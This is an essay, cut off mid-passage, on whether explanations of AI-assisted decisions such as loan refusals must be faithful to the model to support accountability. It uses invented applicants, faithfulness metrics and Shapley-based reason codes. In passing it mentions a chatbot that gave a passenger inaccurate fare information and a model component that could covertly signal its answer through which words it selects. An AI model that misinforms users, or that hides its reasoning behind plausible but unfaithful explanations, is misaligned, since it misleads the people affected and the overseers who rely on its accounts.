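# Whether explanations must be correct to support accountability for AI decisions

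## Accountability, answerability and explanation

Banks, employers and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. Accountability means that somebody has to answer for these decisions by saying why a decision came out as it did, taking questions about it, and bearing the consequences if the answer is poor. The answer is usually an explanation, such as a letter from a bank telling an applicant why it turned her down.

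People disagree about how good that explanation has to be. Some think it must be true of what the system did with her application, while others think it is enough for the bank to have good reasons for the refusal, whatever happened inside the software. Loose vocabulary makes the dispute harder to follow. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2020), in *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?*, complain that people often wrongly use "explainability" and "accountability" interchangeably.

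### A model that scores loan applicants

A model is a procedure that turns facts about a case into an output, such as a score or a recommendation. The facts that go in are its input features. Here is an invented model with three of them, which a lender uses to score everyone who applies for a loan:

score = 4 × income (in tens of thousands of euros) − 6 × missed payments − 5 if the applicant lives in a flagged postcode

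The lender approves anyone who scores 10 or more. Ana earns 40,000 euros, has one missed payment and lives in a flagged postcode. Her score is 16 − 6 − 5 = 5, so the lender refuses her.

Real models range from formulas about this simple to systems with billions of adjustable numbers. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) read the European Union AI Act's definition of an AI system as covering everything from logistic regression (a weighted sum of features, converted into a probability) to complex machine learning.

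A model is opaque, or a "black box", when people cannot tell why it gave a particular output. Baldoni and colleagues note that even the designers of some machine-learning systems can offer only mathematical or statistical considerations, not a reason in meaningful terms. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) draws on British regulatory guidance to identify three properties of the easiest models to interpret. Such models are linear (a change in a feature moves the output at a constant rate), monotonic (the change always moves the output in the same direction) and sparse (there are few features and few interactions between them). The lender's formula has all three properties. Because it is linear, an extra 10,000 euros of income adds four points whether the applicant is rich or poor.

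Ana still cannot see any of this because the lender has not shown her the formula. Opacity can come from commercial secrecy or strategy as well as from complexity. Other things can also get in the way of a proper answer. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, do not limit the problem to black boxes, because an official can misunderstand a tool that its programmers understand well.

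### The actor and the forum

Much of the work on AI accountability starts from a definition from public administration. Bovens (2007) set it out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* while examining whether European Union bodies were accountable to anyone. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question and judge the actor, which may face consequences.

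In the case of a loan, the lender first tells the forum what it did and on what grounds. The forum then questions the lender, and may doubt whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate. After the forum passes judgement, the lender may face a fine, an order to pay compensation, a reversal of the decision, or just bad publicity. Bovens adds that the actor must be obliged to come forward and must give the account to a specific forum, so publishing information for the general public does not count.

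Scholars have argued about whether the last step belongs in the definition, and some would stop at reporting, justifying and debating. Bovens includes the possibility of sanctions because without it he sees no difference between being held to account and "non-committal provision of information". But he prefers the wider word "consequences", because many ombudsmen obtain redress without being able to punish anybody formally, and a forum may also reward an actor. Including consequences seems right for lending, because a lender that faced no possible consequences for what it told Ana would not be accountable to her.

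Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the scheme to AI and adds a step in which the judgement leads to changes in the system. For Kun, the purpose of accountability is to steer future behaviour, and sanctions are a tool for doing so. Kun also observes that work on accountable AI tends to concentrate on the request for information and the response, and often leaves out the discussion that should follow. A refusal letter with no contact name or number also leaves out this discussion.

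"Accountable" is also a term of praise, meaning roughly "open and conscientious". Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010) distinguishes this virtue from the mechanism by which a forum calls an actor to account. A lender can be open and conscientious without being answerable to any forum, but Ana would then have no way to hold it to account.

### Owing an answer and facing the consequences

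The definition combines two features of accountability that can apply to different people. *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies* (Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2022) separates the duty to give an explanation from being held responsible, which covers blame, demands for apology, compensation and punishment. More people usually have the duty to explain than face the consequences. For example, after an accident, an employee may have to give evidence in court even though the employer owed the victim the legal duty and is therefore liable.

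Answerability is the part of accountability that consists of the duty to give others an account and respond to their questions. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, uses "answerability" for the whole accountability relation, including consequences. The narrower sense is more useful for a question about explanations because it separates what the lender must tell Ana from what anyone may do to the lender afterwards.

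*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a philosophical account of what answering involves. In its example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her correspondence, and over some weeks it declines a student's requests for supervision. She owes the student an answer. She can justify the pattern by saying that the agent ranked the requests correctly and nothing went wrong. She can excuse it by saying that her instructions should have singled out supervision requests, but that she could not reasonably have known that. She can also deny that the agent caused the harm, argue that her role did not require her to prevent that harm, or apologise. Blame becomes an issue only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

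Baum and colleagues hold that the student still has a right to an answer even if the professor cannot reconstruct what the agent weighed. By the same reasoning, a lender cannot refuse to answer because its model is opaque. But if an answer is still possible without a technical explanation, then answering is not simply the same as explaining how the model works.

Baum and colleagues also claim that answerability is strict, meaning that it does not depend on fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He holds that people answer only for what reflects their own judgement, and only if they had the opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what they did. They have no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that anyone with a duty to guard against a type of harm has an earlier opportunity to take precautions, which is a way of responding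 to those reasons. The disagreement hardly matters in Ana's case, because the lender chose the features, the weights and the threshold, so the refusal reflects its judgement on either view. But if an opaque model disadvantaged a group in a way nobody could have foreseen, Baum and colleagues would hold the lender answerable, unlike Shoemaker.

### Why the lender answers and the model does not

Some writers describe AI systems as having the capacity to explain. Porter and colleagues treat this as shorthand, arguing that machines lack this capacity and that certain techniques help people to explain what machines do. That argument was easier to make in 2022 than it is now, when a language model will produce a fluent reply to any "why?". A stronger argument that AI systems cannot be accountable rests on what accountability requires besides explanation. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and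 colleagues (2026) analysed 15 papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals. They compare being accountable with being a company director, in that it is a status institutions confer on those they expect to justify their conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. One engineering manager told them, "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". An AI system has no money or liberty to lose and does not understand what a punishment is for.

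In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot. A passenger named Moffatt had relied on inaccurate information about fares from the chatbot. The airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", as quoted in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024).

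A dissenting paper, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), considers autonomous agents whose owners nobody can identify, and recommends developing ways to hold either the AI itself or some associated entity accountable. That may be sensible for such agents, but it has little relevance to a loan decision, where the applicant knows which company turned her down.

Knowing the company does not settle who inside it must answer. A vendor may have built the formula, an analyst picked the postcodes, a manager set the threshold and a clerk sent the letter. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and lists four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can pursue the organisation as a whole, its highest official, any member at all, or each individual in proportion to what they did. He finds the individual approach the fairest for punishment, but pursuing the organisation has a great practical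 advantage, because an outsider need not find out who did what, which Ana can hardly be expected to do.

Within an organisation, the duty to answer risks falling on whoever is nearest to the decision. Loi and Spielkamp point out that answerability is only formal if the public can demand answers from a tool's end user but not from that user's managers or the tool's developer. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) therefore requires that the humans who bear responsibility have both real discretion and something to lose. A clerk who can be disciplined for a refusal but had no power to change it meets only the second condition.

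### Who asks, and what they need to know

Bovens identifies at least five kinds of forum that public bodies face: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. Each requires different information and applies different criteria, so the same conduct can satisfy one forum but not another. A private lender faces a similar set. The table applies this idea to Ana's lender and takes the needs of managers and courts from Williams and colleagues.

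| Forum | What the lender accounts for | What the forum needs |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | The refusal of her own application | The grounds in her case, in words she can follow |
| The lender's management | How staff and software performed | What the system was for, what happened, who made which choices, whom it affected |
| A court | Compliance with specific legal duties | Evidence that lay people can understand, and disclosure to the other side |
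| A regulator or auditor | Conduct across all applications | Records, and a way to examine or test the system |
| Professional peers | The competence of those who built the model | The design choices and the evidence behind them |
| The press and interest groups | Effects on particular groups or districts | Overall results and the policy behind them |

Ana's own position in this list is weak because she can ask questions and form an opinion of the lender but cannot fine it or overturn the refusal. Bovens allows for this, since the consequences need not come from the forum itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to act. Ana can similarly take her complaint to a regulator or a court, but she has to know that there is something to complain about, and often her only evidence is what the lender told her.

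### Transparency, explanation and justification

Transparency means that relevant information about a system is available, such as the fact that it exists, the data it uses and perhaps its code. The lender would be transparent if it posted its formula on its website. Bovens regards transparency as only a prerequisite for accountability, because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine the information.

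An explanation is a statement to a particular audience of why a decision came out as it did. Williams and colleagues describe the operator as selecting from the available information and conveying the selection to that audience. This selection makes an explanation usable, but it is also a weakness, because the party whose conduct is in question decides what to leave out. They therefore emphasise "reviewability", an idea from earlier work by Norval and others, which lets the other side obtain the information it needs to assess the system for itself.

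A justification states why a decision is right or permitted under some norm. Porter and colleagues distinguish it from a description and a causal explanation, using the example of a system that recommends insulin. "The system recommended insulin" describes an output. "The insulin caused the patient's glucose to go down" gives a cause. "Insulin is right because simpler treatments have failed" gives a reason in favour, and only this last statement is a justification. Technical methods for explaining models can show which features had the most weight, or approximate how the output would change with a different input, but they cannot show that the weights were good ones. The developers or users have to argue for that themselves, and Porter and colleagues warn that they may be tempted to use the technical data to avoid doing so.

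For Ana, "your missed payment lost you six points" is an explanation. "People who miss payments are more likely to default, so a lender may take missed payments into account" is an attempt at justification. The justification could be sound even if the lender's model had never looked at her payment record, but whether the explanation is true depends on what the model did with her application. Researchers call this accuracy about the model's behavior faithfulness.

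An explanation can be true and still be inadequate. Baldoni and colleagues imagine a customer at a cash machine who types "one hundred" instead of "100". The component that reads the input reports an alphabetical character at the start of the string. The report is correct but nearly useless, because it does not show that the customer typed words where the machine needed digits. Loi and Spielkamp describe a public official who ranks job candidates with a rating tool and truthfully gives her reasons: she has many candidates and little time, and the tool looks fair and accurate to her. No reasonable person should accept her answer, because she was poorly trained and does not know that the tool is unsuitable for this post, or why it ranks people as it does.

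### What the lender told Ana

The lender's letter to Ana gives one reason, "you missed a payment". She did miss one, and it lowered her score, but the letter does not mention her postcode, which lowered it by another five points. She would have got the loan either with a clean payment record, scoring 11, or with her actual record at an unflagged address, scoring 10.

Ana has a short, clear statement from the right party, and nothing in it is false. The lender could probably defend its practice of counting missed payments. But she does not know that her address counted against her, and nothing in the letter would lead her to ask. Has the lender given her the answer it owes her?

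## What makes an explanation correct

To judge whether the lender's letter is correct, Ana needs to know what it is supposed to describe. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation of a language-processing model faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) asks how accurately the explanation reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. The second wording suits the lender better because its formula does arithmetic rather than reasoning, so a correct explanation here means one that is faithful in that sense.

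### Faithful, plausible and complete

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its readers. Ana's letter is very plausible because everyone knows that lenders dislike missed payments, and it would be just as plausible if the formula ignored payment records. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of software that learns to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. The training rewards text that resembles a human reason, whether or not it describes what the model did. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it, for example to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

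Explanations can help people work better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with this system because the silly explanations make them distrust the wrong outputs, even though every explanation is false. Asking people to grade explanations for faithfulness doesn't work either, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

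In real models too, the more plausible of two explanations can be the less faithful one. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven collections of texts in which people had marked the passages supporting the right answer. It ranked words by their importance to a model, using either the model's attention weights (internal numbers it uses when combining words) or gradients (how far the output would shift if a word's representation changed slightly). The attention rankings agreed better with the human markings on six of the seven collections, though sometimes only slightly. But on all seven, deleting the words that attention ranked highest lowered the model's confidence less than deleting the gradient method's choices, so the model depended less on the words attention picked.

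Completeness is how much of what mattered the explanation includes. Ana's letter does badly here, because it leaves out her postcode. Some omissions are harmless. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, compare a simple explanation to a neuroscience professor's summary of a finding for undergraduates, which drops details that a colleague would want. But Ana's postcode is hardly a detail, as it accounts for five of the eleven points she lost. (The word has other uses. Shanklin and colleagues note that some researchers use "completeness" as a synonym for faithfulness, and a technical "completeness axiom" requires only that a set of importance numbers add up to a certain difference between two scores.)

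Whether a true but partial explanation is faithful depends on what its readers take it to claim, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They examined models in which one component selects some words from a text and a second makes a prediction from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second component saw nothing else. But the first component could choose the answer itself and signal it through its selection, for instance by selecting words near the beginning for one answer and near the end for the other. To test this, they trained another classifier to guess a model's output from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it guessed right 69% of the time for one model. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that this does not prove the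 model signalled its answers this way, only that nothing rules it out.

A reader of these explanations assumes that the words mattered because of their meaning, so a formally faithful explanation could mislead her. Similarly, Ana will probably read "you missed a payment" as the only reason for the refusal, when it was one of two.

A faithful explanation is also not necessarily a good justification. The lender could truthfully say that it counted the postcode and still have no acceptable defence for doing so.

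### Right decisions with wrong explanations

Phillips and colleagues treat the accuracy of an explanation as separate from the accuracy of the decision, because either can be right when the other is wrong. Four more applicants to Ana's lender show the possible combinations. A refusal counts as right here if the applicant would have failed to repay.

Ben, Carla, Dev and Elif each earn 30,000 euros. Ben and Carla each have two missed payments and live in unflagged postcodes. They score 0, and both would have defaulted. Dev and Elif have clean records and live in flagged postcodes. They score 7, and both would have repaid. The lender refuses all four, but tells Carla and Elif that their credit histories are too short, even though the formula doesn't use the length of a credit history.

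| | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | Ben: "you missed two payments" | Carla: "your credit history is too short" |
| Wrong decision | Dev: "you live in a flagged postcode" | Elif: "your credit history is too short" |

Ben and Carla had identical applications and results, so we cannot tell from the quality of the decision which of their letters is true. The same goes for Dev and Elif. Dev at least knows what to object to, but Elif may spend two years building a credit history and then fail again by the same three points.

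The lender can also check the accuracy of its explanations more easily than the accuracy of its predictions. It can compare its letters with its formula in an afternoon, but it will never find out whether Dev would have repaid, because it didn't lend him the money.

### The calculation and the decision around it

A faithful explanation accurately describes the model's calculation. But the decision to refuse Ana also involved the data that went into the formula, the threshold and perhaps a member of staff. Phillips and colleagues similarly distinguish a system's output from its process, which includes the system's design, workflow and underlying data.

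Suppose Ana never missed a payment, but a credit bureau confused her with somebody who did. The explanation "Your missed payment lost you six points" would still describe the calculation correctly.

The threshold can matter just as much. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed at the US bank Wells Fargo for choosing the reasons to give declined applicants. In its example, a model estimates each applicant's probability of default, and the lender declines anyone above 0.25. One declined applicant has an estimate of 0.294, which the method attributes mainly to how recently she first took out credit. That may be true of the model, but a lender with a threshold of 0.30 would have accepted her with the same record. If the lender had lowered its threshold the week before because it was short of funds,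 she would want to know that too.

Nair and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions are usually more complex, and that a person guided by the model may make them. Shanklin and colleagues leave human intervention out of their analysis of this method. This simplification is sensible for studying how to test explanations of models, but it limits what the tests can establish. If the lender let its clerks approve anyone who scored at least 5, and a clerk turned Ana down after an irritable phone call, an explanation of her score could pass every test and still omit the reason she has no loan.

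### Testing an explanation by changing the input

Most tests of faithfulness change the input, run the model again and check whether the result fits the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues set out three such tests, all of which use a number s(x) that measures how strongly the model supports the outcome in question when the input is x. For a refusal by Ana's lender, s(x) can be the number of points by which an applicant falls short of 10. Ana scored 5, so her s(x) is 10 − 5 = 5.

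Two of the tests come from DeYoung and colleagues and apply to an explanation that names a set of features, R:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because removing the features that mattered should weaken the case for refusal. A low sufficiency score is also good, despite the name, because it means the named features support the refusal almost as strongly on their own as the whole application did.

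We have to define "removed". In Ana's case, we use it to mean setting a mark against her to "none", so that she has no missed payment or no flagged postcode, without changing her income.

| Reason named | Score with it removed | Score with only it kept | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 11, approved | 10, approved | 6 | 5 |
| Postcode | 10, approved | 11, approved | 5 | 6 |
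| Both | 16, approved | 5, refused | 11 | 0 |

The reason in Ana's letter passes the removal test, because she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed the payment. But it fails the sufficiency test, because she would also have got the loan if the missed payment had been the only factor against her. The postcode alone also fails the sufficiency test, so only the two together pass both tests.

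An explanation that listed every feature would also pass both tests, so an explanation can score well just by being longer. A fair comparison uses explanations of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compared methods at fixed shares of the words in a text, and Shanklin and colleagues compared letters that gave the same number of reasons.

The third test comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. It applies to feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its share in the output:

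infidelity = E[(φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of importance numbers and I is a change to the input. The product φ · I is the change in s that the explanation predicts, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual change. E is the average over the input changes the tester chose. Lower infidelity is better.

Suppose half the changes remove Ana's missed payment and the other half remove her flagged postcode. An explanation that gives 6 points to the payment and 5 to the postcode predicts both results exactly, so its infidelity is 0. If her letter in effect gives 6 points to the payment and 0 to the postcode, it predicts the first result exactly but is off by 5 on the second, so its infidelity is (0 + 25) / 2 = 12.5.

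Infidelity is a demanding standard because an explanation must get the size of each feature's effect right. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) calls this "quantitative" faithfulness and distinguishes it from a weaker "qualitative" kind, which requires only that each feature pushed the output in the direction claimed. Giving 10 points to the payment and 1 to the postcode would meet the weaker requirement but fail the stronger one. The paper concedes that there are different ways to quantify a feature's impact on the output, so whether the sizes are right can depend on the method used.

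### Why the tests disagree

For Ana's lender, comprehensiveness and sufficiency always rank the possible reasons in the same order. The marks against her total eleven points, so the more points one reason accounts for, the fewer the rest account for. The same holds for any model that adds up separate contributions, provided that both tests remove features in the same way. Many models don't work like this because their features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another.

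Shanklin and colleagues prove that the three tests can then rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They construct a model with four features, each either present or absent. The model gives a score of 20 when all four are present, and removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 by itself lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. The tests rank three explanations, each of which assigns its own importance numbers to the features.

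| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each test. The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing each feature on its own, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 are almost useless without the others, and keeping only those two leaves a score of 1. Keeping only features 2 and 3 leaves a score of 7, the best of the three pairs. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone has little effect, but removing both lowers the score by 19 points, because each can largely substitute for the other. The model itself behaves reasonably, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

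Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also disagree in practice. DeYoung and colleagues found that gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness for all seven collections of texts, but attention beat gradients on sufficiency for five of them. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) reports a similar split in a model that reads cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predicts which articles the applicants allege a state has violated. With a training penalty intended to make the model fairer, its explanations scored worse on sufficiency in all five training runs. The average went from 0.128 to 0.170 when the top 5% of the text was kept. Comprehensiveness barely changed, so an auditor who used only that measure would have missed the decline.

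To find out where such disagreements come from, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight tests in a common form. The designer of such a test must choose which altered inputs to compare with the real one, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results into one number. In Ana's case, the first choice can determine whether her missed payment counts as a reason. If a typical applicant also has one missed payment, and "removing" a feature means replacing it with the typical value, then removing Ana's missed payment changes nothing, so it doesn't count.

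Tests of an explanation's faithfulness may disagree for several reasons. People might have different ideas of what faithfulness is, as when one person wants an explanation to match the model's internal steps and another cares only about how outputs respond to inputs. Or they might agree on what to measure but make different errors in measuring it. Shanklin and colleagues think the main problem is instead that people share a general requirement, that the explanation be accurate about the model's behaviour, but leave details unspecified that each test fills in differently. For example, a list of important features could mean that the decision depended on them, or that they would have been enough to produce it. Until someone specifies which meaning is intended, there is no fact about whether the list is accurate.

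This seems right about comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which test two different claims, but it is less convincing as an account of the whole field. The common form only fits tests that judge an explanation by the model's scores on different inputs, so the eight tests had to share that standard. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to tests of this type and exclude, for example, a procedure that retrains the model. Someone who wants explanations to trace a model's internal steps still disagrees with them about what faithfulness is.

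### How one bank chooses its reasons

The choice of test matters in practice for US lenders, which must by law state the principal reasons for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues use the Wells Fargo method as their case study. The bank's researchers, Nair and colleagues, first pick a reference, the profile of an applicant the lender would approve. They then divide the difference between the refused applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors using Shapley values, a technique from game theory. This technique switches the factors one at a time from one applicant's values to the other's, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each switch. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

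Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated records of 50,000 customers. For the applicant with a default probability of 0.294, the age of her credit accounted for 59% of the difference and recent credit inquiries for 36%. For another applicant, with a probability of 0.858, overdue accounts accounted for 76% and credit age for 30%. These two shares add up to more than 100% because another factor counted slightly in the applicant's favour.

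Although the bank's researchers did not present the method as a test of faithfulness, Shanklin and colleagues show mathematically that it always picks the reasons that do best on one particular test. This test repeatedly replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values. A letter does better if the model's score falls further when the group includes more of the factors the letter names. A bank that adopts the method therefore also adopts a definition of a correct explanation, and should be able to defend that definition.

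The choice of reference needs defending. Nair and colleagues allow any approved profile, and the one in their example has a default probability of 0.016, far below the threshold of 0.25. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the threshold. The letter has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approved her, and she needs to know where she fell short of approval rather than how she compares with an excellent customer.

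That advice helps, but Ana's case suggests that it still leaves several references to choose from. She could be compared with any of three people who would just get a loan from her lender. The first is like Ana but has a clean record, which makes the missed payment her only problem. The second is like Ana but lives at an unflagged address, which makes the postcode her only problem. The third has Ana's record and postcode but earns 52,500 euros, just enough to score 10, which makes her income the problem. All three are close to the threshold, and the shares add up exactly in each comparison. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that an exact sum does not show that the reference was appropriate. That paper averages over several approved references, which would let more than one of Ana's problems appear, but somebody still has to decide how much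 weight each reference gets.

Nair and colleagues combine ten overlapping variables into five groups, because closely related variables otherwise split the attribution arbitrarily. But the paper also notes that a large share of the attribution for a group such as revolving credit does not establish whether the applicant owed too much, had too low a limit or used too much of it. The lender has to know which of these reasons to put in the letter.

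The problem is harder when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of her credit limit together add 4 to her risk score, but add nothing separately. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, 2 for each factor, so a letter with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the figure for credit use was a mistake in her file, she would have no reason from the letter to check it.

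The obvious remedy, ranking each factor by what would happen if it alone changed, fails when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad and both are. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any blame in this ranking. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that handles both cases, and conclude that a lender using Shapley values has to argue that dividing joint effects among the factors serves applicants better than pointing them to the most useful correction.

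### Whether "correct" has one meaning

Some researchers are pessimistic because the tests disagree. Shanklin and colleagues cite one team that found such measures too unreliable for real use, and another that questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for a certain family of neural networks. Shanklin and colleagues themselves argue that "correct" has one general meaning, accuracy about the model's behaviour, which becomes definite only in a particular setting. Whoever chooses the test has to justify it by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

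It is also unclear how strict the test should be. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because any explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it somewhere. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and work out how much is enough for a given use. That is good advice for a large neural network, but Ana's lender has less reason to give an inexact explanation, since its entire formula would fit on the back of the letter.

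A lender might choose whichever test its letters already pass. Requiring it to justify the choice is a safeguard only if someone else can reject the justification. People can reasonably disagree about which test suits a loan refusal, but Carla's letter fails all of them. The letter gives a short credit history as the reason, which the formula never used. Removing that feature changes nothing, keeping only that feature would get her the loan, and any attribution that gives it all the weight predicts the wrong result when her missed payments are removed.

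Ana's letter is the harder case because it passes the removal test but its reasons are not sufficient for the refusal. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the American duty to give reasons is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants correct errors or improve their chances. The removal test alone does little to discourage discrimination. Ana's missed payment and her postcode both pass it, so a lender that would rather not discuss postcodes can name only the missed payment. If the lender's reasons must also be sufficient for the refusal, it has to mention the postcode.

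## The argument that answerability requires correct explanations

The lender told Elif that her credit history was too short, although its formula never used her credit history. A test of faithfulness can show that this explanation is false, but not that the lender owed her a better one. The lender might say that it had a duty to give her a reason and that it did.

One argument against this reply starts from the purpose of the duty:

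1. A lender owes an account of a refusal so that the applicant, or a court or regulator she turns to, can judge what the lender did.
2. What the lender did includes the grounds on which it refused her, and not just the refusal.
3. Anyone who relies on a false account of those grounds judges something that the lender did not do.
4. An account that stops people from judging what the lender did cannot fulfil a duty whose purpose is to let them judge it.
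5. Therefore a false account of the grounds does not fulfil the duty, however convincing it is.

The third premise only covers people who rely on the account. A regulator who distrusts the letter and reads the formula can still judge the lender properly, but the letter has not helped. The premise also needs to be limited to falsehoods that could change somebody's judgement. If a letter said Ana missed a payment in March when she had missed it in April, she would still be judging the same refusal on the same grounds.

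### What the account is for

The first premise is open to challenge because reasons can serve several purposes. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four in law: giving reasons can make decisions better and more just, help people to challenge them, respect the people on both sides as capable of acting for reasons, and strengthen the decision-maker's authority. They conclude that the explanations AI systems produce for ordinary users serve only the last purpose well, and so they worry about manipulation. A false letter can strengthen a lender's authority as much as a true one. But if strengthening authority were the only purpose of giving reasons, it would be hard to see why the lender owed the letter to Elif rather than to its own shareholders.

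The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends the first premise more fully in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). In her account, a right limits what decision-makers may do. It must protect an important interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives and without imposing too great a burden. She argues that a right to explanation protects "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules, plan around them, and challenge mistakes and unfairness. This interest matters most when people cannot avoid an institution that has power over them. She includes private institutions if they distribute goods that people need as a matter of justice.

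Vredenburgh holds that explanations must be "both true and intelligible" to serve this interest. People who believe a false explanation may change their behaviour without getting a better result, or fail to hold the decision-maker to account. Elif could work on her credit history to no effect and never complain about the postcode rule.

*No right to an explanation*, an article forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that people lack such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. If that is correct, many decision-makers could refuse people without giving reasons, but it would not follow that they could give false ones. Unlike a refusal without reasons, which leaves Elif uninformed, a false reason can lead her to work on the wrong problem.

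### Two lenders with the same decisions

Suppose two banks, Alder and Birch, use the lender's formula and approve the same people. Both refuse Dev, who falls three points short because of his flagged postcode. Alder tells him, "you live in a flagged postcode." Birch tells him, "you have not been in your job long enough." Birch's reason is respectable, and Dev did start his job only eight months ago, but the formula does not use the length of a job.

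The two banks lend to the same people and have the same defaults, so looking only at their decisions reveals no difference between them. But Alder's letter lets Dev ask why his address should count against him, and a regulator who collects such letters can see which districts they come from. If Dev complains about Birch, a tribunal might find that the length of a job is a fair criterion and so approve a rule that Birch does not use.

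A second applicant, Gwen, has the same income and record as Dev and has also been in her job for eight months, but her postcode is unflagged. She scores 12, and both banks approve her. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) propose in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the decision, and why similar cases came out differently. Alder's letter can answer all three, but Birch's gets all three wrong. Dev would have to know about Gwen to find this out.

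A bank owes an account to somebody else so that it does not settle by itself whether its rules are sound. Birch might reply that it had nothing to hide because its postcode rule is sound. It may be, but so far only Birch has considered the question.

### An explanation that is true by luck

A third bank, Cedar, uses the same formula, but the clerk who writes its letters has never seen the formula. She lists three unfavourable facts about Dev (his new job, his short credit history and his postcode) and rolls a die to choose one. The roll lands on the postcode, so Dev gets the same letter Alder sent.

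The numbered argument does not count against this letter, because Dev relies on a true account and can judge what Cedar did. The argument shows that a correct explanation is necessary, but not that it is enough.

Cedar still falls short, because answering includes responding to questions. If Dev asks how the clerk knows that his postcode mattered, she has nothing to tell him. He also cannot see the formula, so he has good reason to believe the letter only if the bank can find out what the formula did. Cedar therefore owes him a procedure that would have produced a different letter if the formula had treated him differently. The die was not such a procedure, and two of its three possible results would have misled him.

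### American courts and the grounds of a decision

Officials gave bad reasons for their decisions long before they used software, and courts have had to decide how to respond. The standard American rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. They paid about $328,000 for shares that the final plan would have converted into new stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The Commission found no fraud, but ruled that the managers must give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles of fairness that courts had already established.

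The Court found no such principles. The Commission then offered a different defence, based on its long experience of reorganisations and managers' power over them. The Court accepted that these grounds might have justified the order, but the Commission had not acted on them when it made the order. The Court had to measure the Commission's action by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

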